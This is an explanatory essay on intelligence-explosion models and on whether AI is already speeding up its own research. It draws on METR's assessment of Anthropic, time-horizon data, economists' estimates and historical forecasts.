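In the first loop, if *A* starts at 1, it rises to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits within two years and one month. It never reaches infinity, because the generation times are Yampolskiy's series again, now in years, and their total has no limit. In the second loop, *A* gains only about 69 in the first fifty years and about 415 in the first 99, but it reaches infinity soon afterwards.

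Anyone worried about machines suddenly surpassing people should fear the first loop far more than the second, even though only the second has a singularity in the mathematical sense. A sceptic's proof that growth can't reach infinity therefore doesn't show that the growth will be manageable. Believers make a similar mistake if they take a formula that does reach infinity as proof that something dramatic will happen soon.

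### The four-year singularity

In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published a simple model in which each generation takes half as long as the one before, so the total time stays finite. Yudkowsky made an argument with the same numbers eleven years later. In his version, AIs that do research keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on, and the doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years in total.

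According to Ord, Moravec later found that the total time can be finite even if speeds don't double with each generation. If the *n*th generation of computers is *n*² times as fast as the first, the generations take 2 × (1 + ¼ + 1/9 + …) years in total, or about 3.3. If it is only *n* times as fast, they take 2 × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + …) years, a sum that grows without limit.

The arithmetic is right, but Solomonoff assumed that each doubling needs the same amount of work, and doublings in chips have needed more and more. Chip factories also take time to build, however fast their designers think. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered a version that doesn't depend on building factories, in which AI systems cut the time it takes to train their successors. They did not suggest that this could go on indefinitely.

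Ord thinks it highly unlikely that any generation time can approach zero. Among the loops he considers, developing a new way of printing chips takes decades, improving the training process takes months, and rewriting the software that steers a finished model takes seconds. The quickest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon unless the slower ones continue too.

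A minimum generation time prevents growth from becoming infinite in a finite time, but growth may still be large. Suppose that in Solomonoff's example no doubling could take less than a month. The first five doublings would take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and the rest a month each. After five years, computers would be 262,144 times as fast. Ord finds a similar sequence plausible for AI as a whole, in which ordinary exponential growth is followed by a period when the growth rate climbs, then a much faster exponential, and finally a plateau.

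This makes an explosion hard to recognise from data. If AI improved by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, *A* would never reach infinity, although many people would conclude from the first three months that AI was heading for a singularity. Both of Ord's conditions depend on what happens in all later generations, so no measurement over a limited period can confirm or exclude a singularity unless one assumes a particular formula. Measured values of *r* still provide some evidence for an explosion if they are above 1, and against it if they are below.

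Some measures can also become infinite after only a small improvement. Engineers often rate a machine by its average time between failures, which becomes infinite if the machine's reliability rises from 99 per cent to 100 per cent. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete, behaves in much the same way. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still be poor at learning new things.

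### Estimates for fully automated research

The best-known recent estimate of the loop's strength comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026). The 22 authors include Eth, Davidson, the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They ask what would happen after AI took over all AI research.

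Their paper also uses the letter *r*, but for the ratio *λ*/*β* instead of Ord's 1 + *λ* − *β*. Both quantities are above 1 when *λ* is larger than *β* and below 1 when it is smaller, but using one in a formula meant for the other gives the wrong speed. With *λ* at 0.8 and *β* at 0.5, for example, the ratio is 1.6 and Ord's exponent is 1.3.

Researchers can estimate the ratio from historical data. If algorithms have improved and research effort has grown at steady rates, dividing the rate of algorithmic improvement by the growth rate of research effort gives *λ*/*β*. For three areas of AI research, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill obtained central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, all in the explosive range above 1. But their 90 per cent ranges were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

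Averaging the central estimates gives a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on recent software progress. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months, after which progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a mathematical study of when such an explosion would occur, uses the same two averages, though only for illustration.

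If the doublings continued past the ninth, the whole infinite series would end after 19 months, only two months later. Chan and colleagues say that real constraints make this result impossible, since researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and computers can run only so fast. They also point out that economists have checked models of this kind mainly against growth of a few per cent a year.

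The average for *λ* is surprising too. A value above 1 means that twice as many researchers get more than twice as much done, whereas Jones's model assumes they get in each other's way. If *λ* were 1 and *β* stayed at 1.01, the exponent would be 0.99 and growth would not accelerate. But the historical growth rates determine only the ratio of the two parameters, so lowering *λ* to 1 would also lower *β*, to about 0.72, and the exponent would be 1.28. By the same method, progress would then take about 23 months to become ten times as fast, instead of 17.

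The ratio may be too high. The data come from years in which computing power was also growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to better ideas may have come from bigger computers. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by counting how many people had published papers, which could bias the result in either direction. The ratio could also be too low, because most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training. Many mediocre researchers may also be unable to replace one genius, so a leap in ability may be worth more than a larger workforce.

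Computing power for experiments could matter more than any of this. If testing ideas requires proportionally more computing as the largest AI systems grow, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an explosion. Chan and colleagues don't know whether testing will require that much. Researchers can already predict a good deal about large models from small ones, but they may learn little from small experiments about what works at the largest scale.

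A sceptic who has shown only that *r* is below 1 hasn't ruled out a burst of progress that most people would call an explosion. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of about 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten. If these replaced 2,000 people, a 10,000-fold increase, research in the slowing case, with *λ* at 0.5 and *β* at 0.8, would at first be 100 times as fast. The growth rate would then fall steadily, but AI would become more than four million times as efficient before the rate returned to its old level. If the old doubling time was 4.5 months, that would take less than two years. Shortages of computing power for experiments would probably prevent a burst this extreme, but not necessarily a smaller one.

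### How strong is the loop now?

AI has not taken over all AI research, so the present loop needs a separate estimate. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one that would continue without any more people, computing power or other outside help. Under their assumptions it requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

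- The return to research: how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. This is the ratio *λ*/*β* again.
- How much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable.
- How much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. From existing data, they estimate the first quantity at 1 and the third at 6.5. The loop then sustains itself if the second exceeds 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 differed by one point.

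To see how close AI has come to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues look at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

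The threshold is less certain than the comparison suggests, because it assumes that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. The table repeats the calculation, changing only this rate.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
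| 3 times (the paper's choice) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the reported 9 per cent would already be enough. But there is reason to expect a higher threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than the paper assumes while algorithms improve at the same rate, the return to research is lower and AI has to contribute more.

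### Is the gap fivefold or tenfold?

Ramez Naam's earlier argument assumed a law about how hard minds are to design, but he now works from measurements. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but estimates that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. He illustrates this with the model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which 15 per cent is less than twice 9 per cent.

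Much of the difference could come from differing estimates of how much AI helps. In a METR survey, technical workers said AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable or productive, well below the fourfold gain at Anthropic. Spread over the same 16 points, this range gives only 2 to 4 per cent a point, and the loop would have to be 3.5 to 7 times as strong. Naam's estimate is reasonable for someone who distrusts the Anthropic figure, as the model's developers also do.

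But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If researchers' productivity stayed flat over the first eight points and quadrupled over the last eight, the average gain would still be 9 per cent a point, but the recent gain would be 19 per cent a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point probably is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

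A weak loop today also doesn't show that the loop would be weak after full automation. While people still do half the work, even a perfect AI can speed up only the other half. Chan and colleagues accept that AI has not reached the threshold, but still conclude that full automation could set off an explosion. Naam asks whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would run away. He can't answer that from the loop's present strength alone, so he also needs his argument that research keeps getting harder and more expensive.

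Economists have found support for that argument. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted a model to the data and found that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely, but it is a finding about *β*, which was well above zero in both worked cases above.

Naam says his estimate could be wrong, asks for better data, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Two of the people who built the economic model call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft in a research note for METR (2026). They see several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and computing power, but find none overwhelming. They can agree with Naam that the measured loop falls short today and still disagree with him about how soon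 it might close the gap.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more confident. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he expects superintelligence by 2030, though he grants that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. His main argument, as Smith summarises it, is that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from useless to outstanding because it could check its answers and practise thousands of times. Patel adds that AI already works at about ten times human speed. If he is right, research could become much faster, which would matter enormously, but a tenfold speed-up raises *k* without changing *r*.

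### Fast progress and self-feeding progress

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev (2026) separates speed from feedback using an idea from epidemiology. A disease spreads if each patient infects more than one other person on average, however many patients there are at first. Burtsev defines a similar reproduction number for AI research as the boost that an improvement gives to later research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. A small extra improvement leads to larger ones in later generations if this number is above 1, but its effects die away if the number is below 1.

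More money, people or computing power can speed up research without changing this number. Slow progress does not rule out a self-feeding loop, because the loop builds up gradually when the number is just above 1. If the number is 1.2 and each development cycle takes six months, an extra improvement can grow by at most about 20 per cent per cycle, which forecasters would find hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year.

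A loop above 1 may also fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of the process than others, which could cause a temporary "growth spurt". For example, if a program uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, AI can at most double the program's efficiency. They also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at finding algorithms but not at most other work. Economic growth might then speed up very little, even while algorithms improved explosively.

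Most of the available figures come from inside single companies, and this could make the loop look weaker than it is. In Burtsev's model, companies also learn from each other's improvements. Suppose one unit of improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 units at the same company in the next cycle and 0.4 at its rival. Each company's improvements would die away on their own, because 0.7 is below 1. But if both companies start with one unit, each has 1.1 units in the next cycle, 1.21 in the one after, and so on. Both companies could therefore correctly measure their own loops as below the threshold while taking part in an intelligence explosion.

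## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

By late 2026, AI was probably speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a good deal. Whether that speed-up is self-reinforcing is a separate question, and most of the bad arguments on both sides come from confusing the two.

### Two years of progress in one

The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic had invited METR to review its internal data, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, headcount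 and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved before and after October 2025, using the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Calculation | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
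| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The main estimate implies that progress is about twice as fast as before, while the lowest would mean a speed-up of only 10%. All the estimates concern well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far they apply to other work.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, then AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

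Readers can't check that attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI are among the redactions. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted report. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

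Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls the report "commissioned by Anthropic" and points out that the company was about to sell shares at a valuation it hoped would be $1.4 trillion. This financial interest is a good reason to want the evidence published, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong. Anthropic also had a reason to prefer a lower number, because its safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress.

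Anthropic wrote in its public August risk report that AI had sped up its research substantially, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it called a speedup of more than twofold plausible. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup from one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the mid-July models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

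### Other explanations for the faster pace

When Anthropic announced its large model Mythos in the spring, the company's index rose by about six months' worth of progress in two months. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, catching up with rivals, or an unusually large training run that Anthropic couldn't keep repeating. He suggested checking whether the next big models were also above the trend.

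Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that by looking only at public models, one can still argue for a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace. The unreleased models in METR's data don't fit that pattern. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well. The figure of 1.9 may therefore combine a one-off gain with a smaller lasting speed-up.

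The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a more troublesome alternative in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Progress across the industry roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Anthropic's models showed no such acceleration that year but had one of about the same size in late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's acceleration, because the coding agents of 2024 weren't good enough, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's shouldn't be the same one-off gain from reasoning training, arriving later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also links the earlier acceleration to reasoning models.

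This objection weakens the case that a steeper line is evidence of self-improvement, since another cause would produce the same line, but it doesn't show that AI contributed little. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so nostalgebraist has to assume that the company took months longer to scale up this kind of training. The two causes could also have worked together. METR had seen other evidence when it credited AI with most of the current acceleration, and without that evidence outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributed.

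### From a share of the code to a speed-up

In May 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had written 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its software. This does not imply that AI now does 80 per cent of the work, or that research goes five times as fast.

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI speeds up 80 hours of that work by a factor of ten. Those 80 hours shrink to 8, but the other 20 don't change. The project now takes 28 hours, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. The table shows the overall speedup when AI speeds up a different share of the work or speeds it up by a different factor.

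| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share goes 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 times overall | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Even 3.6 is too high if coding is only part of the job. If researchers spend half their time writing code and the rest choosing experiments and waiting for results, then 80 per cent of the code is about 40 per cent of the work, which puts them in the first row. Reviewing what Claude writes also takes them time. On the other hand, AI may help them choose experiments, which the share of code would not measure.

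In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system sped up an important piece of the software for training Gemini by 23 per cent. Total training time fell by only 1 per cent, which implies that this piece had taken about a twentieth of the total.

The volume of code is also a poor measure of productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive, which is a large gain but well short of eightfold.

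Productive researchers are still only one ingredient of progress. Cotra works backwards from METR's doubling to how much AI must be helping them:

1. Capabilities depend on algorithms and on training compute. If training compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as thought. If the two matter equally, and computing for experiments hasn't sped up, researchers must work at the square of that speed, or four to nine times as fast.
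3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary speed-up may be about ten times.

She adds that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times. The reasoning usefully corrects the assumption that "twice as fast" means researchers are twice as productive. But it assumes that AI caused the doubling, and the tenfold figure doesn't follow if reasoning training caused most of it.

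Anthropic's researchers put their gain from Mythos at about four times, but their own estimate is weak evidence. Todd recalls a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. He preferred an outside estimate of 1.6 times, which would speed up overall progress by only about a fifth.

In May 2026 METR objected that an earlier Anthropic survey had too small a sample, poorly framed questions and overly coarse answer options, and that people are badly calibrated on such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

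These objections also apply when a survey supports the sceptics. Anthropic had cited that survey as evidence that its model was nowhere near automating research. If staff surveys are too unreliable to show a twelvefold gain, they are also too unreliable to show that there is nothing to worry about. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate but avoided the argument from fallacy, agreeing on other grounds that the risk was very low.

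### Longer tasks

METR defines an AI system's time horizon as the length of task it can complete with 50% reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Dan Williams notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that the horizon for software tasks has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every three to four months since 2024. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 a year, while doubling every three and a half months multiplies it by more than ten.

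The change dates from 2024, when AI could do little AI research. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error to which companies were devoting a rapidly growing share of their computing power. That share can't grow forever, so the essay predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which has not shown up yet. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks to METR's suite and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But exponential growth has a constant doubling time, and self-feeding acceleration would require the doubling time to keep shrinking.

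The measurements are also too rough to show a small change of pace. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or about a year of progress at the recent rate. Few of the tasks were that long, and METR often had to guess how long people would take to complete them.

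Forecasters also don't know how long a horizon would show that AI could do a programmer's whole job. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubt that any finite horizon would show this, and they have looked for other measures.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from test scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a strong reason not to read a benchmark horizon as the length of job one can hand over to a machine.

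It is weaker evidence about timing. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take a year and a half at the recent pace if the real-work horizon grows as fast as the benchmark horizon. Naam says the gap is widening, which would matter much more, but his OpenAI figures for this cover only June to October.

### Work that machines can't mark

Salvaggio mainly criticizes the kind of test. Companies train models by rewarding answers that a computer can check, so the models get better at coding and mathematics, where such checks are easy. He argues that this doesn't show they are getting better at everything else that self-improvement needs. He is right, and there is some evidence that they aren't getting better at all of it.

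He cites a study from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents worked on research questions from conference submissions that hadn't yet been published. The agents couldn't see the papers, and the human authors graded the agents' work. The agents managed the engineering but failed badly at the research. They kept pursuing obviously fruitless approaches and didn't learn from feedback.

METR's November tests support the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

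These results are evidence against the claim that AI can already run AI research by itself, but much weaker evidence against METR's estimate, which requires only that AI helps people who still choose the questions. Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker until the sound breaks down into noise. This warning applies to full automation, whereas at present people still intervene between the AI's output and its input. METR agrees that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers told it of "signs of life".

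Programs can also check a good deal of AI research, for example by measuring whether a new training method reaches the same score with less computation. An AI with poor judgement about which questions matter could still improve such methods for some time, though nobody knows how much progress this would bring.

### Have discoveries sped up?

If AI were transforming research, signs of it should appear outside AI companies' own tests. For METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush collected public records of discoveries to look for a change of pace around January 2026. By August they had found a sharp acceleration in computer security, some in mathematics, and no clear acceleration in making algorithms more efficient.

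| Record | Earlier | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws reported in OpenSSL | 6 in all of 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Security flaws reported in cURL | 9 in all of 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Combinatorics papers submitted to a large archive | 377 in January 2026 | 743 in July |
| Rating gained by the chess program Stockfish | About 50 points a year | No sign of acceleration |

The first three rows are counts, which don't measure importance. In the first half of 2026, the number of known security flaws grew by 45 per cent compared with the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to exploit grew by only 10 per cent. More papers need not mean more knowledge either. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) examined a large collection of papers in June and found that AI was the fastest-growing subject and that the number of theorems, tables or figures per paper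 had not increased.

Sceptics can point out that progress in algorithmic efficiency, the item closest to self-improvement, is the one that hadn't sped up. That is fair evidence against a strong feedback loop, but it is weaker than it looks because companies have good reason to keep such discoveries secret. METR considers it quite plausible that companies are making them faster without disclosing it. Anthropic also limits how much its public model Fable 5 will help with developing advanced AI, so outsiders can't easily repeat what its own staff do.

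AI had also begun to contribute to the public records. In a contest to train a small image-recognition program as fast as possible, an AI system set the newest recognised record by cutting the previous time of 2.59 seconds by about 23 per cent. That gain wasn't unusually large by past standards, so it shows that AI can do this kind of work but not that the work has sped up.

### From twice as fast to 2027

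On 10 November the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, published new forecasts, and METR's assessment influenced them most. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use several methods to predict that an AI that a company would prefer to all its human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August even the most bullish of them gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

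| Method | When AI could replace human researchers |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste (skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| The project's full model, given a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is less convincing than it looks because they share much of their evidence. At least the middle two depend on Anthropic's figures about itself, and the last depends on METR's redacted attribution. If that attribution is too high, the model's date is too early.

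Another problem is that the full model, even on its most aggressive settings, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up this large by November. Such an unlikely result means the model may be wrong, so it is risky to update it with that result and rely on the new date. Lifland and colleagues admit that they couldn't identify with confidence where the model had failed. When they also added a speed-up of only 1.2-fold for May, the predicted dates moved later.

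An AI-driven speed-up much larger than they expected is still a good reason to forecast earlier dates, even if nobody knows how much earlier, so they were right not to ignore METR. The first method in the table assumes that the recent pace continues without getting any faster, so scepticism about an intelligence explosion isn't a reason to dismiss its forecast.

Believers most often go wrong when they infer a self-sustaining pace from a faster one. In dprkay's version of METR's chart, Anthropic's index has been rising by about 29 points a year, which implies roughly 15 points a year before the break. If AI caused the whole difference and its help then stayed at the same level, scores would keep rising by 29 points a year, in a steeper straight line. AI would be speeding up its own development, but each improvement would not bring the next one sooner. More money and more chips for experiments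 could also produce the steeper line, and METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out every effect of higher spending.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR's failure to find one is some evidence that none is close, but how much depends on how hard METR was able to look, and the public can't tell.

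### What AI researchers expect

Researchers' opinions can't replace these measurements. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

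The 80 per cent figure can't be generalised to all AI researchers, because people who think about the subject a lot were more likely to be in the sample. The interviewers invited 182 people, some found by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion" and others through recommendations and professional contacts. The interviews also took place before the acceleration that METR measured.

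The disagreements are more informative. University researchers were more doubtful about explosive growth than company researchers, who may know more or may have convinced themselves that such growth is likely. The interviews can't show which. The definition given to participants also mixed two claims that need to be kept separate in this debate. It described each AI as developing the next "faster and better than the last time, resulting in exponential growth", but generations that keep getting faster and better would normally produce growth faster than exponential.

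Seventeen of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI with advanced coding or research skills for themselves. METR's chart already depends on unreleased models. If these researchers are right, public evidence will lag further behind the most advanced AI.

### Evidence that would tell the two sides apart

The most useful evidence would be a second speedup in AI progress. A single speedup could come from either a growing feedback loop or one new training method, but only the loop would be expected to produce another.

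| Observation | If improvement feeds on itself | If the gain was a one-off |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scores over the next year | The line steepens again | The line stays as steep or flattens |
| OpenAI, which already had its reasoning break in 2024 | A second break, once its coding agents are good enough | No second break |
| Progress with people and computing power held constant | Keeps getting faster | Slows as ideas get harder to find |

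The second row is the most direct response to nostalgebraist, because reasoning training can be introduced only once. The third row is the closest to a real test of a self-sustaining loop, but no company is likely to freeze its hiring and computing power to run it. A chip shortage might meet part of that condition by keeping computing power from growing.

Companies could also test how much AI helps by randomly choosing which research teams get their newest model for three months, then comparing how much each team improved its algorithms. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tools of early 2025 slowed experienced developers down, while later ones seem to speed them up. Such experiments are difficult, however, and METR's randomised trial became unreliable once many developers were reluctant to work without AI. Repeating the experiment with each new model would show whether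 the gain for each point on the capabilities index is rising towards the level at which the loop would sustain itself.

Salvaggio's objection will be much weaker if METR's staff start to find AI-designed tests useful and agents learn to abandon research ideas that aren't working, while the pace keeps rising. He will have identified a real bottleneck if scores on checkable tasks keep climbing but these abilities don't improve.

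Companies' decisions could make all these comparisons unreliable. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) carries a report that Anthropic is delaying the training of its next model over concerns about safety and self-improvement, and is imposing a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement. If the scores of Anthropic's models flatten in 2027, sceptics will have to account for the effect of the delay before concluding that the self-improvement loop was weak.

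## What follows when an argument turns out to be bad

In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling and proposed a "Law of Acceleration". He later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A century after Adams, Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent. Fisher and Severini, who recount both forecasts, put American internet use at about 92 per cent and still rising. They add that Modis had called his figure notional.

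Adams was wrong about 2025, but a singularity could still come later. Modis was wrong about 72 per cent, but internet use will certainly level off, because it can't pass 100 per cent. Concluding from either mistake that the forecaster's general idea was false would be the argument from fallacy. Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock has no good reason for his belief, but he may happen to be right. *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence* argues that bad reasoning doesn't produce "antitrue" conclusions that one can negate to get the truth.

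Refuting an argument doesn't show that its conclusion is false. Good never justified his claim that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, but one may still happen. Similarly, Yudkowsky's reply refutes Chollet's argument that an intelligence explosion is impossible without showing that one will ever happen.

Someone who points out this mistake can also go on to make it. Suppose a sceptic argues that there will be no singularity because Kurzweil's milestone charts are worthless. A believer who correctly points out the fallacy, but then concludes that the singularity is coming, has made the same mistake. Wood was right that critics dismiss the singularity because some enthusiasts exaggerate it, but exposing the critics' error doesn't make a singularity any more likely.

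### Thirteen rebuttals

In November 2011 Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute, writing as lukeprog, began a page of criticisms of the intelligence explosion. He eventually listed thirteen, each with at least one quotation followed by his response. The physicist David Deutsch saw no reason to single out AI when the world already has billions of human minds, and Muehlhauser answered that machines are faster and easier to copy. The inventor Jeff Hawkins argued that intelligent machines would need slow training in each field. Muehlhauser replied that a machine spread across the internet could learn from billions of copies of itself at once. When another critic compared singularities to extraterrestrial life and said that we would have seen one by now, Muehlhauser wrote only "Not true" in response.

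A successful reply to an objection only cancels the objection. Even if all thirteen responses are correct, they don't make the case for an intelligence explosion stronger than it was before the criticisms, though reading them can easily give that impression. Suppose a reader gave an explosion a 30 per cent chance before she heard any of the criticisms. If Hawkins had persuaded her to lower it to 20 per cent, finding out that he was wrong should bring her back to 30. If she had never heard his objection, she should stay at 30.

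In the comments on lukeprog's page, antigonus distinguished undercutting objections from what amount to rebuttals. Undercutting the arguments for an intelligence explosion only moves its probability back towards what it was before anyone considered those arguments. Undercutting a critic's argument works the same way.

Some of lukeprog's responses both answer an objection and support the claim itself. The speed and copyability of software are reasons to expect fast improvement, and they would be equally good reasons if Deutsch had never objected. A reader should count them once, as evidence for the claim, no matter how many critics they answer.

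A reader called MileyCyrus criticized the case for the singularity as "Too much theory, not enough empirical evidence". Refuting other critics doesn't answer that criticism. Lukeprog largely conceded the point, calling some of the existing evidence old and incomplete and asking for more researchers to assess it. Another reader suggested that software able to discover and prove interesting theorems would be a useful stepping stone, and said that nothing available in 2011 could prove something like Fermat's Last Theorem. Claude's part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the kind of evidence that reader asked for and, whoever won the arguments of 2011, a good reason to think more highly of what machines can do.

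Lukeprog's readers were mostly sympathetic to the idea of an intelligence explosion, but many disliked the page. One called it "the kid version" and asked where the good opposing arguments were. Antigonus said it read like "singularity apologetics". Giles objected that the layout gave the impression that no criticism would appear until lukeprog had an answer to it. He suggested writing the most convincing attack possible, including replies to the obvious defences, and putting the defence on another page.

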